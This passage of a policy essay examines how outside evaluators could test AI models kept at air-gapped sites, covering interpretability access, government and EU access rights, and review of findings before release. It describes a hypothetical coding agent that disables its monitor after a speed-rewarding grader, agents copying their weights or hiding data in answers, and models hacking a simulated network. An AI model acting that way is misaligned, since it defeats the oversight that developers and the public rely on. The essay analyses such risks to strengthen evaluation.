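A researcher who stays on site for months would face the same signing rules but could work on other studies while waiting for approvals. They could also ask the model's engineers why an experiment failed and help them build signed tools flexible enough for outside researchers' questions.

The closest case is Goodfire, one of the four groups in the pilots that OpenAI announced in November 2026. According to OpenAI's text, which Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's interpretability researchers will work inside the company and use Goodfire's own software to analyse its models. Their main tasks are monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire plans to publish some of them.

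OpenAI's site isn't air-gapped. On an SL5 site, Goodfire would probably have to show its source code to the developer before anyone signed the software, and that code is a commercial secret too.

Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help. Goodfire also has unusual ties to two rival developers. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes it as backed by Anthropic, and Mowshowitz relays a report that it turned down OpenAI's approach. This matters little if the aim is to help OpenAI fix its models, but more if the public is to rely on Goodfire's word that a model is safe. OpenAI doesn't describe giving such assurances as part of Goodfire's role.

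### How far open models can replace access

The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the leading closed models by an average of only four months on its combined measure of ability.

The estimate depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier forum post, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Public questions can end up in training data, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth. An isolated model could be even further ahead, because a company may never release it for comparison.

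For much interpretability research, a few months' lag hardly matters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Much better open models were available by then. The researchers probably lacked the chips and engineering to use them. Opening an isolated model to visitors wouldn't fix that, but services such as the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) might.

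Open models can support experiments that are impossible with weights alone. Ai2, a research institute, publishes its training data and methods as well as its models. In September 2026 it described how Goodfire used them to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and test fixes. A visitor to an isolated site would need the developer's training data to do the same.

General questions are therefore best studied on open models, where other people can repeat the work. For example, researchers can find out whether truth probes tend to learn negation by mistake, how to correct for it, and whether the correction works on models of different sizes.

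Research on open models can't show whether a particular closed model has an internal signal for lying that its developer's monitor misses, because different models may store the information in different places or not have it at all. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that ordinary access to a closed model, which provides only text, can't support claims about its internal mechanisms. They say that open weights are sometimes enough to support such claims about an open model, but that some questions also require training data or code.

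Goodfire recently found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that the model relies mostly on relatively few neurons at any moment. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) thinks some of Goodfire's work probably carries over to closed models, but notes that outsiders can't tell because the designs aren't public. A developer could help settle this with fairly little effort by running the finished program on its isolated model and releasing only the percentage increase in prediction error.

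### What academics would lose

Doctoral students do much of the experimental work in universities, and they would find it hard to get through SL5 vetting. It involves months of waiting and limits on later jobs, which is a lot to ask of someone about to look for a first job. Students from abroad would find it harder still, because private vetting relies on records that a company can lawfully obtain, and there may be few of these for someone who grew up in another country. The US government catalogue that the draft builds on also lists citizenship and nationality among the criteria for screening outside developers.

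Security staff would reply that the site was built to be this cautious. A state that can spend $1 billion on an operation can also pay for a promising student's doctorate, or threaten a student's family at home.

Dividing the work is a partial remedy. The student designs the study and writes the code on an open model, and a vetted colleague runs the code on the isolated model and brings back the approved results. The student can still co-author the paper, but can't look through the raw activations for something odd, which is often how researchers get their next idea.

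Academics also need to publish. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing results on models that exist only inside the company, and a student couldn't base a thesis on results they can't publish. The developer has reason to restrict publication, because a detailed account of a model's internals could help a rival build a similar one. Thiergart and colleagues count such research among the assets an SL5 site should protect. Before starting, the two sides could agree on a list of results the academics may always publish, such as a probe's accuracy and the effect of a push on the model's activations, along with the code as tested on an open model.

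A developer may also worry about its trade secrets if university researchers on the project advise another developer. The university could set up what Brundage and colleagues call a "clean team", whose members see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions. That might reassure the developer during the project, but not after a team member leaves for a rival.

Replication is already difficult with commercial models. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers in which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores changed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Commercial services also add hidden instructions and filters around the model, so outsiders can't tell which part produced a result.

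A developer could do better on both counts at an isolated site by keeping the exact checkpoint and the signed program, and by running the model without the extra parts. A second vetted team, chosen by someone other than the first, could then repeat the study under almost identical conditions. Michaelov and colleagues want commercial providers to keep old versions available for a reasonable period. An isolated developer could promise the same for any model that appears in a published paper, since storing a terabyte costs very little. Most scientists would still have to trust the two teams, so the paper should include a parallel experiment on an open model that anyone can repeat.

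## Government evaluators and legal rights of access

Many government evaluators already hold security clearances, so they would find it much easier than students to get into an isolated site. The US government also has the kind of guarded rooms that the SL5 draft requires, and people who are used to working in them.

Governments also hold knowledge that private evaluators can't lawfully get. US law makes information about nuclear weapon design secret, in principle even when a private physicist works it out alone. A cleared weapons scientist can check a model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb against a real design, which a private evaluator can't do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that working out how a model could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about the methods and the people who might use them.

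Tests that draw on classified knowledge have to be secret too. A list of questions about a nerve agent would show which production steps the government considers hardest, and the scoring guide would contain the correct answers. A developer's staff usually can't see either without clearance, so the developer might learn that its model failed but not which answer was dangerous. That makes the fault hard to fix. In 2024, AISI was still working out how to tell developers about findings that involve national security.

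AISI also wants developers to guarantee that they won't log its tests, which conflicts with the SL5 draft's rule on logging escorted visitors. As a compromise, AISI and the developer could keep an encrypted log that neither can decrypt alone, and open it only if they suspect a breach.

### American and British agreements with developers

The main US evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

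NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, some on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and a group of national security experts called the TRAINS Taskforce gives regular feedback. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, though NIST gives no example of such a test.

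Cleared evaluators could run a classified test of an air-gapped model at the developer's site, or the developer could carry an encrypted copy of the model to a government building. There, the evaluators could use their own machines and keep their questions secret from the developer. But the developer would then depend on the government to protect the copy, and governments sometimes fail to keep secrets. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency.

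AISI works with OpenAI and Anthropic on a voluntary basis, alongside CAISI. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mentions access to non-public tools and safeguard details. AISI also asks for a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, a way to fine-tune it, and regular conversations with the staff who know it best. To protect what it receives, AISI divides its staff into need-to-know groups and gives each company and each test a code name.

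AISI designs and approves its experiments, and drafts the form of its report, before it gets the model. It does this to save time before a release, but the practice would be especially useful on an isolated site, where the developer could screen the test files and sign the code before the evaluators arrive.

### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published a test of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to take over AISI's small, weakly defended practice network. Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers gave it stronger security and did not deliberately leave a way in.

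*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for corporate systems, management, and research and development. The US security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Each model started on a machine loaded with hacking tools, with access to the network but no login. AISI's only instruction was to take control of the research section by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can use to log in.

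| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve runs is a small sample, but GPT-6.2 Astra would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them if its true success rate were below about 78%.

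The models did original security research along the way. They formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier practice networks.

The conditions also helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder over 15 hours. One Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A badly configured router also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they didn't have to break in through its outer computers. The results are better evidence about what the models can do once inside a network than about how they would get in. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, so these advantages alone don't explain the newer models' success.

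#### Running it on a disconnected model

AISI could probably have run this test without an internet connection. Zero Energy uses no cloud services, and everything the model has to attack is inside the simulation. A model that couldn't download extra tools might do somewhat worse, though these two models could make their own.

The computing would be manageable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 tokens a second. Twelve runs at once would need about 16,000 a second, which three or four of the eight-chip servers assumed earlier for testing checkpoints could handle. The real need may be smaller, because such totals usually include text the model reads, which takes less computing than text it writes.

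Getting the test into the site would be harder. AISI would have to bring in a simulated network and a machine full of hacking tools, which the SL5 draft's screening software should flag. It would also have to put its hardest test on machines owned by the company whose next model it wants to examine. Both problems would be smaller if the developer took the model to a government building, because the simulated network could stay where it was.

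If such a test is run on site, a mistake like the router error could let a model that is very good at breaking into networks reach the developer's own systems. The practice network and the copy of the model should therefore be in an evaluation enclave.

### The EU's right to demand access

CAISI and AISI need the developer's consent to access a model, but the European Union has had a legal power to demand access since August 2026. Under the current text of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 92*), the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate a model if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance with the law, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses faces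 a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The phrase "technical means" is vague, so the European Commission adopted detailed rules in July. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists access to the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the system's internal state while it runs, including permission to change that state. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, supported the broad list in its comments on the draft.

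The power to demand employee-level access may be less useful than it seems on an SL5 site, where employees can't use notebooks near the weights or run unsigned code. A developer could offer an EU official the same restricted access and argue that it had complied. But the regulation also bans constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", so the Commission could reply that rules suited to employees still prevent an evaluator from doing the job.

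Several other provisions conflict with an SL5 site's rules:

| The Commission can require | An SL5 site would | A possible solution |
|---|---|---|
| Access free of constraints that materially impede the evaluation | Have no outside connection | Run the same tests on site or in an evaluation enclave |
| A minimum speed for the test system | Limit the data leaving the weight enclave | Do the scoring inside and take out the results |
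| No logging of its access, where confidentiality requires this | Log everything visitors do | Keep a sealed log |
| Access without undue delay | Take months to vet an unescorted visitor | Vet some of the Commission's experts in advance |

The regulation doesn't mention air gaps, and nobody has yet tested how it applies to an air-gapped facility. Developers normally have to send information to the Commission digitally, but in exceptional circumstances they can send it by registered mail or, if that is also impractical, deliver it by hand. This exception could matter for transcripts of a hacking test, which may contain working attack code, because the Commission treats a digital file containing malware as not received.

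A bigger problem is that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models may not cover a model that a company keeps on an isolated network for its own research. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission might argue that the isolated model is a later version of one already on sale, but the developer could dispute this in court.

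### Audits, reports and voluntary promises

Under the EU code of practice, companies commit to using outside evaluators, with an exception for a company that searches early and still can't find a qualified one. An isolated developer could end up relying on this exception for every model, since few qualified people would also pass its vetting. To keep the exception rare, the developer should start vetting evaluators well before it needs them.

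An auditor conducting the annual audit under Illinois' SB 315 can check much of a company's compliance through records and interviews, without running code near the weights. Because the audit recurs every year, an isolated developer also has a reason to vet an audit team once and keep it cleared. However, the audit doesn't necessarily include new tests of the model. If a company promised only to run its own safety tests, the auditor could confirm that it ran them without learning whether they were any good.

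California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and send the summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An air gap hardly affects this duty, because staff can review a short document and carry it out of the facility. But the company writes the summary, and the law gives officials no right to check its claims by testing the model.

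OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Each company is to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

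*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. That timetable would be too short for an SL5 site, where an auditor hired at the end of December would probably still need an escort in January. The auditor's contract will matter more than the accord, because the contract can specify which rooms, records and models the auditor may examine.

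### Whether governments should be the main outside check

Supporters of a leading role for governments can argue that a hostile state, the threat an SL5 site exists to stop, might place a spy in a small private evaluator, and that private vetting might miss the spy. Governments have more experience of finding spies and can use intelligence records that a company can't see. They can also pass laws that require access, and their evaluators are publicly funded, so they don't depend on the developer for income.

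These advantages require preparation. OpenAI's proposed federal framework includes outside audits and tests for severe risks, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised it for leaving out steps that would have to come first. The same problem applies to air-gapped facilities, where a law requiring government tests would achieve little if the agency had no cleared AI researchers or secure machines that could run the model.

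Secrecy is a serious objection to government testing. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing whether models can find software flaws or support sophisticated cyberattacks, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. There are good reasons to hide individual questions about weapons, but hiding the general rules is harder to justify, because without them the public can't tell how demanding the tests are.

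Governments can also put pressure on their own evaluators. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI's previous director, Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, was pushed out after four days. The Trump administration gave CAISI its current name in 2025, when it was the AI Safety Institute, but its main work has stayed much the same. The change of director could make the next one more cautious about publishing unwelcome test results, though it doesn't prove that anyone altered a result.

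A government may also want the abilities that its evaluators find. If a model is very good at breaking into foreign networks, an intelligence agency could see it as useful and prefer to keep the finding quiet. People in other countries would then bear some of the risk without knowing about it. NIST lists understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of the agreements, alongside product improvements.

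Governments should lead evaluations of weapons and hacking risks, where judging a model's answers may take classified knowledge. They have less of an advantage in checking how a company monitors its own AI agents. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring with one person and no reported use of classified information. For that work, a government could be most useful by giving private evaluators security clearances and letting them use its secure buildings, provided it doesn't choose only the evaluators it likes.

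### An EU official and a disconnected American site

Suppose an American company keeps its best model on an air-gapped network in Texas and sells an older version in Europe. The EU's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, warns that the Texas model may be able to attack power grids. An official at the EU's AI Office wants to run 5,000 prompts and a hacking test on it.

The first legal question is whether the AI Act covers the new model. If the company uses the model only for internal research, its lawyers will argue that the Act doesn't apply. While the two sides argue, the AI Office can begin a structured dialogue, an optional conversation about the company's own tests and safeguards. The company might answer some questions to avoid a public dispute.

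Suppose the Commission wins the argument and formally requests an API connection, and the company replies that none exists and that creating one would break the air gap. The official could reasonably accept that answer if the company offers another way to run the same tests. Offering remote tests of the older version wouldn't be enough, since the warning concerns the new one.

The Commission can fine the company for withholding access, but it has no police power in the United States. An official who travelled to Texas would need an escort, since it is unclear whether a foreign citizen could pass the vetting. The US government could also object. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it, so the company might need a licence if those rules covered what the official would see.

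Sending the model to Brussels would avoid the visit but put the weights in another country. The company would almost certainly refuse, and the US government might forbid it. CAISI could run the test for the Commission, but the Commission would have to reveal its questions and trust a foreign government's account of the answers.

The Commission would do better to appoint an independent expert who already holds a US clearance. The July regulation lets it keep a standing list of experts, so the company could vet a few before any dispute. The company can comment on the choice but has no veto. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months, which could count against many of the most experienced evaluators. The US government could also stop the work by withdrawing the expert's clearance.

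The expert would run the prompts and the hacking test in an evaluation enclave in Texas. After a security review, someone would take the scores and selected transcripts to Brussels, by hand if necessary. The official could question the expert about the results but couldn't personally repeat the test.

If the company refuses even this, the Commission can fine it up to €1.5 billion, assuming annual turnover of €50 billion. The company might argue that it hadn't broken the law intentionally or negligently, especially if a US order had forbidden it to cooperate. In urgent cases the Commission can also keep a model off the European market before formal proceedings begin, but that would have little effect on a company that intends to keep the new model in Texas for its own use.

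## Reviewing and releasing what evaluators find

On an air-gapped site, an evaluator's notes stay on the developer's machines until someone carries them out. The weight enclave caps outbound data, but even a two-page summary can do harm. The developer therefore needs output review, a check of each item that an evaluator wants to take away.

A report on a hacking test might describe the developer's training methods, which a rival could copy. A transcript proving that a model can help someone make a nerve agent gives the same help to anyone who reads it. An account of how an agent evaded the company's monitors would help future attackers. And because someone who controls the model's servers can hide stolen data in the wording of its answers, even an ordinary transcript might contain a password.

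The same check lets the developer suppress bad results, because the reviewers usually work for it. They could call a failure rate confidential, or hold a report until the model it covers is out of date. They could also approve the conclusion but remove the evidence, leaving the evaluator to make a serious accusation without support.

It helps to decide separately whether each item may leave the building and whether the public may read it. A transcript with a working attack could go to a government agency on an encrypted drive without appearing in a public report. If one office decides both questions at once, it will tend to keep the transcript from everyone.

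### Output review for health and statistical data

Health services and statistical offices have run similar checks for years. They let outside researchers analyse confidential records, such as hospital admissions or tax returns, inside a trusted research environment. This is a secure computer system that researchers can't copy anything out of themselves. Britain's Office for National Statistics runs one called the Secure Research Service. OpenSAFELY, which covers family doctors' records, is stricter because researchers write their code on dummy data and never see a patient's record.

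After finishing a table or chart, a researcher submits a request to release it, explaining what it shows and how many people it covers. A trained checker looks for anything that could identify a person or a company, and in many environments a second checker repeats the check independently. If they refuse to release the file, they give their reasons, and the researcher can fix the problem, perhaps by merging two age groups, and apply again.

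Many of the rules concern small counts. A common one bars any table with a cell that covers fewer than 10 people, though the threshold varies. OpenSAFELY tells researchers to remove counts of seven or below and round the rest to the nearest five. Checkers also look for totals dominated by one company, since its competitors could work out its turnover from the total. They generally treat statistical model results as low risk, because each number is calculated from many records.

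Two tables that are harmless separately can identify someone when combined. Suppose one shows 46 patients with a rare condition in a county, and a later one, which leaves out people over 90, shows 45. Both pass the rule of 10, but subtracting reveals that one patient is over 90. Checkers therefore need a record of earlier releases.

Review services often aim to answer requests within about a week, although complicated ones can take longer. Error rates are hard to measure because a mistaken release usually goes unnoticed unless someone exploits it.

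### Transcripts and model internals

Summaries of a model's internals fit this system well. A probe's accuracy, for example, is calculated from thousands of measurements and reveals little about any one of them. The probe itself is riskier to release because it has one weight for each value in the layer it reads, which reveals the layer's width. Raw activations should stay inside the facility.

The rule on small numbers, under which a checker removes every count below 10, would be harmful in a safety test. If an agent tried to copy its own weights once in 3,000 episodes, applying the rule would hide what may be the most important result of the evaluation.

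Transcripts are the hardest to check because someone has to read them. A 200-kilobyte transcript has about 33,000 words, which takes one person more than two hours at 250 words a minute. If two people each read all 10,000 transcripts from the earlier example, they would spend about 44,000 hours between them, or more than 20 years of full-time work for one person. If they each read only 20, they would spend about 90 hours between them, or a little over a working week each.

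The evaluator should expect to take scores for every run out of the facility, but full transcripts for only a few. It should choose some of those transcripts because they show the worst behaviour and others at random, so that readers can also see typical behaviour. Software can search the remaining transcripts for passwords and the names of secret projects on a list, in case the evaluator needs to take out more transcripts later.

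A reviewer who reads a transcript won't catch data hidden in its wording. Paraphrasing the transcript can destroy most hidden messages, but a paraphrase is weaker evidence than the original. A reasonable compromise is to release the paraphrase, keep the original on site, and publish the original's hash so that a later inspector can confirm that nobody has altered it.

A developer's employee who checks a report on the developer's model may care a great deal whether the findings are favorable, while an official who checks a table of cancer patients usually has little reason to care whether the survival rate is good or bad. A procedure for checking AI findings therefore needs protections that research environments mostly do without.

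### A procedure for AI findings

No developer has published a procedure for releasing findings from an air-gapped site. The procedure below takes its request and double-check steps from research environments, and most of its other steps from proposals and pilots in AI.

1. The evaluator sorts the material into results, examples, test methods and details about the developer, and notes which conclusion each item supports.
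2. Two people check each item against a closed list of reasons for withholding it. At least one of them works outside the team under assessment.
3. They reply by a fixed deadline, perhaps ten working days for a report and one for an urgent warning.
4. The evaluator marks every redaction in the published report, with the reason and the rough length of what is missing.
5. The evaluator states whether each redaction affects the conclusion. The developer can't redact this statement.
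6. An oversight body receives the full report.
7. The evaluator can appeal to someone who had no part in the original decision.

The list of reasons for redaction should be short. It could cover weights and passwords, trade secrets, instructions for causing serious harm, security weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed, and personal data. Embarrassment and legal exposure should not be on it. Charnock and colleagues likewise recommend that the developer have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information and that the evaluator keep editorial control, so that the developer can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

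"Trade secrets" is the entry most open to abuse, since a company could apply it to almost anything about an unreleased model. The agreement should name some things that never count as trade secrets, such as failure rates, the number of tests and the questions the evaluator couldn't answer.

If the developer misses the review deadline, the dispute should go to the oversight body, and the evaluator should be allowed to announce that the review is overdue, which can be done without taking any file out. In an ordinary contract, the developer's silence could count as consent, but that would be unsafe on an isolated site because an unread file might contain stolen data.

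Unfixed weaknesses need a different time limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors would give developers time to fix findings before publication. Software security researchers often allow 90 days. The evaluator could report immediately that a monitor has a serious gap, then release the details when the developer fixes it or the time runs out, whichever comes first. Without a deadline, a developer could keep a finding secret by never fixing the problem. If the details would still be dangerous after the deadline, the oversight body could extend it, but the public should know about the extension.

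The oversight body might be a committee of the board. Charnock and colleagues suggest OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually a government body for serious concerns the company has failed to resolve. At an isolated site, the body's members would have to read the full report in a guarded room, so the developer should start vetting them before the evaluation begins.

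Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months, and developers to publish a reply that lists which recommendations they will adopt. A schedule makes it harder to hide a finding by delaying a report, because readers will notice that it is missing.

### One finding from test to publication

Suppose an evaluator gives an isolated coding agent 2,000 tasks, and in 36 of them the agent switches off the program that monitors it. The training records suggest a cause. The automated grader gave extra credit for speed, and agents that switched off the monitor finished sooner. The evaluator submits four items for review:

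| Item | Developer's objection | Decision | What the public reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate | It will alarm customers | Release, because alarm is not on the list | The agent switched off its monitor in 36 of 2,000 tasks (1.8%) |
| A transcript of one failure | It shows working commands that would still defeat the monitor | Remove the commands until the developer fixes the monitor, for up to 90 days | The agent's reasoning, with marked gaps where the commands were |
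| The prompt | None, but the evaluator wants to reuse the test | Withhold at the evaluator's request | A description of the task and its permissions |
| The grader's exact scoring formula | It is a trade secret | Redact the formula | The grader rewarded speed, which may have encouraged the behaviour |

The unredacted material is enough to support the evaluator's first conclusion, that the agent sometimes switches off its monitor, because that conclusion doesn't depend on the redacted formula. The second conclusion, that the grader caused the behaviour, depends heavily on the formula, and without it readers can't judge how large the bonus for speed was. The evaluator should tell readers this and state separately how the redactions affect each conclusion, because a single statement that "redactions did not affect our conclusions" would be true only of the first.

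The evaluator might also appeal and ask to publish the bonus as a share of the total score, which would help readers judge the cause without revealing the rest of the formula. If the appeal fails, the oversight body still has the formula and can ask the developer whether it has changed the grader.

The prompt shows that evaluators withhold things too, sometimes for good reasons. They should mark their own redactions in the same way and give the oversight body the full text.

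### Publication terms in use

Developers' published terms have changed a good deal within about a year. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included excerpts from its contracts with pre-release testers. Testers had to get written approval before publishing anything. The contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models, any work based on those outputs, and the contract terms as confidential. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

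OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers did publish reports. METR's report on GPT-5 was lightly redacted. Sato, who works at METR, said the review removed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. According to Sato, these cuts didn't change METR's conclusions or tone, and such a review was reasonable for a public report that wasn't meant as formal oversight. That reasoning is weaker for an isolated model, because the evaluator's report may be the only outside check.

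In June 2026, METR still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A legal team can judge whether text breaches a confidentiality agreement, but a communications team's role is harder to justify because its usual job is to protect the company's reputation.

For its report on AI agents inside four companies, METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote the public version. An evaluator reporting on several companies can sometimes describe a problem without naming the company, which may make approval easier to get, but this isn't possible when the report covers only one isolated model.

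#### Apollo Research's terms

Apollo Research will publish two reports on its pilot at OpenAI, one on training and one on tests, internal use and monitoring. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the pilot.

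The rule on conversations with employees is stricter and requires either independent evidence or OpenAI's formal confirmation. The terms call this confirmation an attestation, but it is unrelated to hardware attestation. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells the evaluators that nobody read the monitoring alerts for two weeks in August. The evaluators could look for logs that show when staff opened each alert. If there are no logs, the evaluators would need OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refuses, readers may learn only that the evaluators couldn't settle whether staff read the alerts. The rule weakens the evidence on bad habits that leave no written record, which would most benefit developers that keep poor records.

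#### Transluce's terms

Transluce keeps editorial control of its report but must show it to OpenAI before release. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will send the full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which also hears disputes over redactions. The published terms don't specify whether the committee can overrule a redaction.

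If an isolated developer copied OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models, the public could learn nothing from an evaluation of a model the developer never releases. The committee would still see the findings, but no one else outside management could act on them.

An isolated developer should therefore agree in advance to a minimum public statement about any model that evaluators examine. The statement could give the safety claim the evaluators tested, the number of tests, the main result and whether redactions affected that result. It could fit on a page and need not describe how the model works.

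| Assessment | Developer's power over publication | What the evaluator can disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests under OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Written approval required | The contract's terms are confidential |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Communications and legal approval required | METR disclosed the requirement |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Can request redactions and decline to confirm what staff said | How either one limits the conclusions |
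| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

The October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues covers the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented on the draft, but did not change the review's conclusions.

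Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its own report. METR had read the internal version, and those examples led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of the company's safeguards.

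Someone who read only Anthropic's public report could have agreed with its conclusion for the wrong reason. The reason matters for later models, because a risk that is low only because models have limited abilities will grow as they improve, unless the safeguards improve too. The review also shows that an evaluator can publish a report with no redactions and still be unable to show readers what changed its mind. Evaluators should therefore report whether their conclusions depend on anything missing from the developer's documents.

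#### The November assessment

Anthropic redacted much more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had seen unreleased models' test scores, figures on computing power and forecasts for a future model, and had interviewed staff. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

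METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some items were hard to describe without revealing them. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Comparing METR's reading with those of outside experts would have been especially useful for such ambiguous evidence, but the redactions prevented this.

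*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow this improvement. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting a report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the company for the rest. A subpoena could give elected officials the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

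Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy. If a detailed account of how the company speeds up its research helped rivals do the same, the whole industry might move faster than safety work could follow. But the same reason applies to almost any useful fact about the company's research, so someone without a commercial interest should decide which facts it justifies withholding.

The private version also differed from the public one in tone. The company publicly reported that AI had greatly increased its pace but not doubled it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low. However, the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up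 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was misleading about a threshold that the company's own staff thought it might have crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator who reads both versions of a document should check whether the public one sounds more certain than the private one, and should be free to publish any important difference.

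METR had already examined redactions in March 2026, when it read the full report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* and discussed what Anthropic planned to remove from the public version. An isolated developer could easily arrange similar outside scrutiny, because the reviewer needs only the document and a room to read it in.

### The OpenAI dismissals

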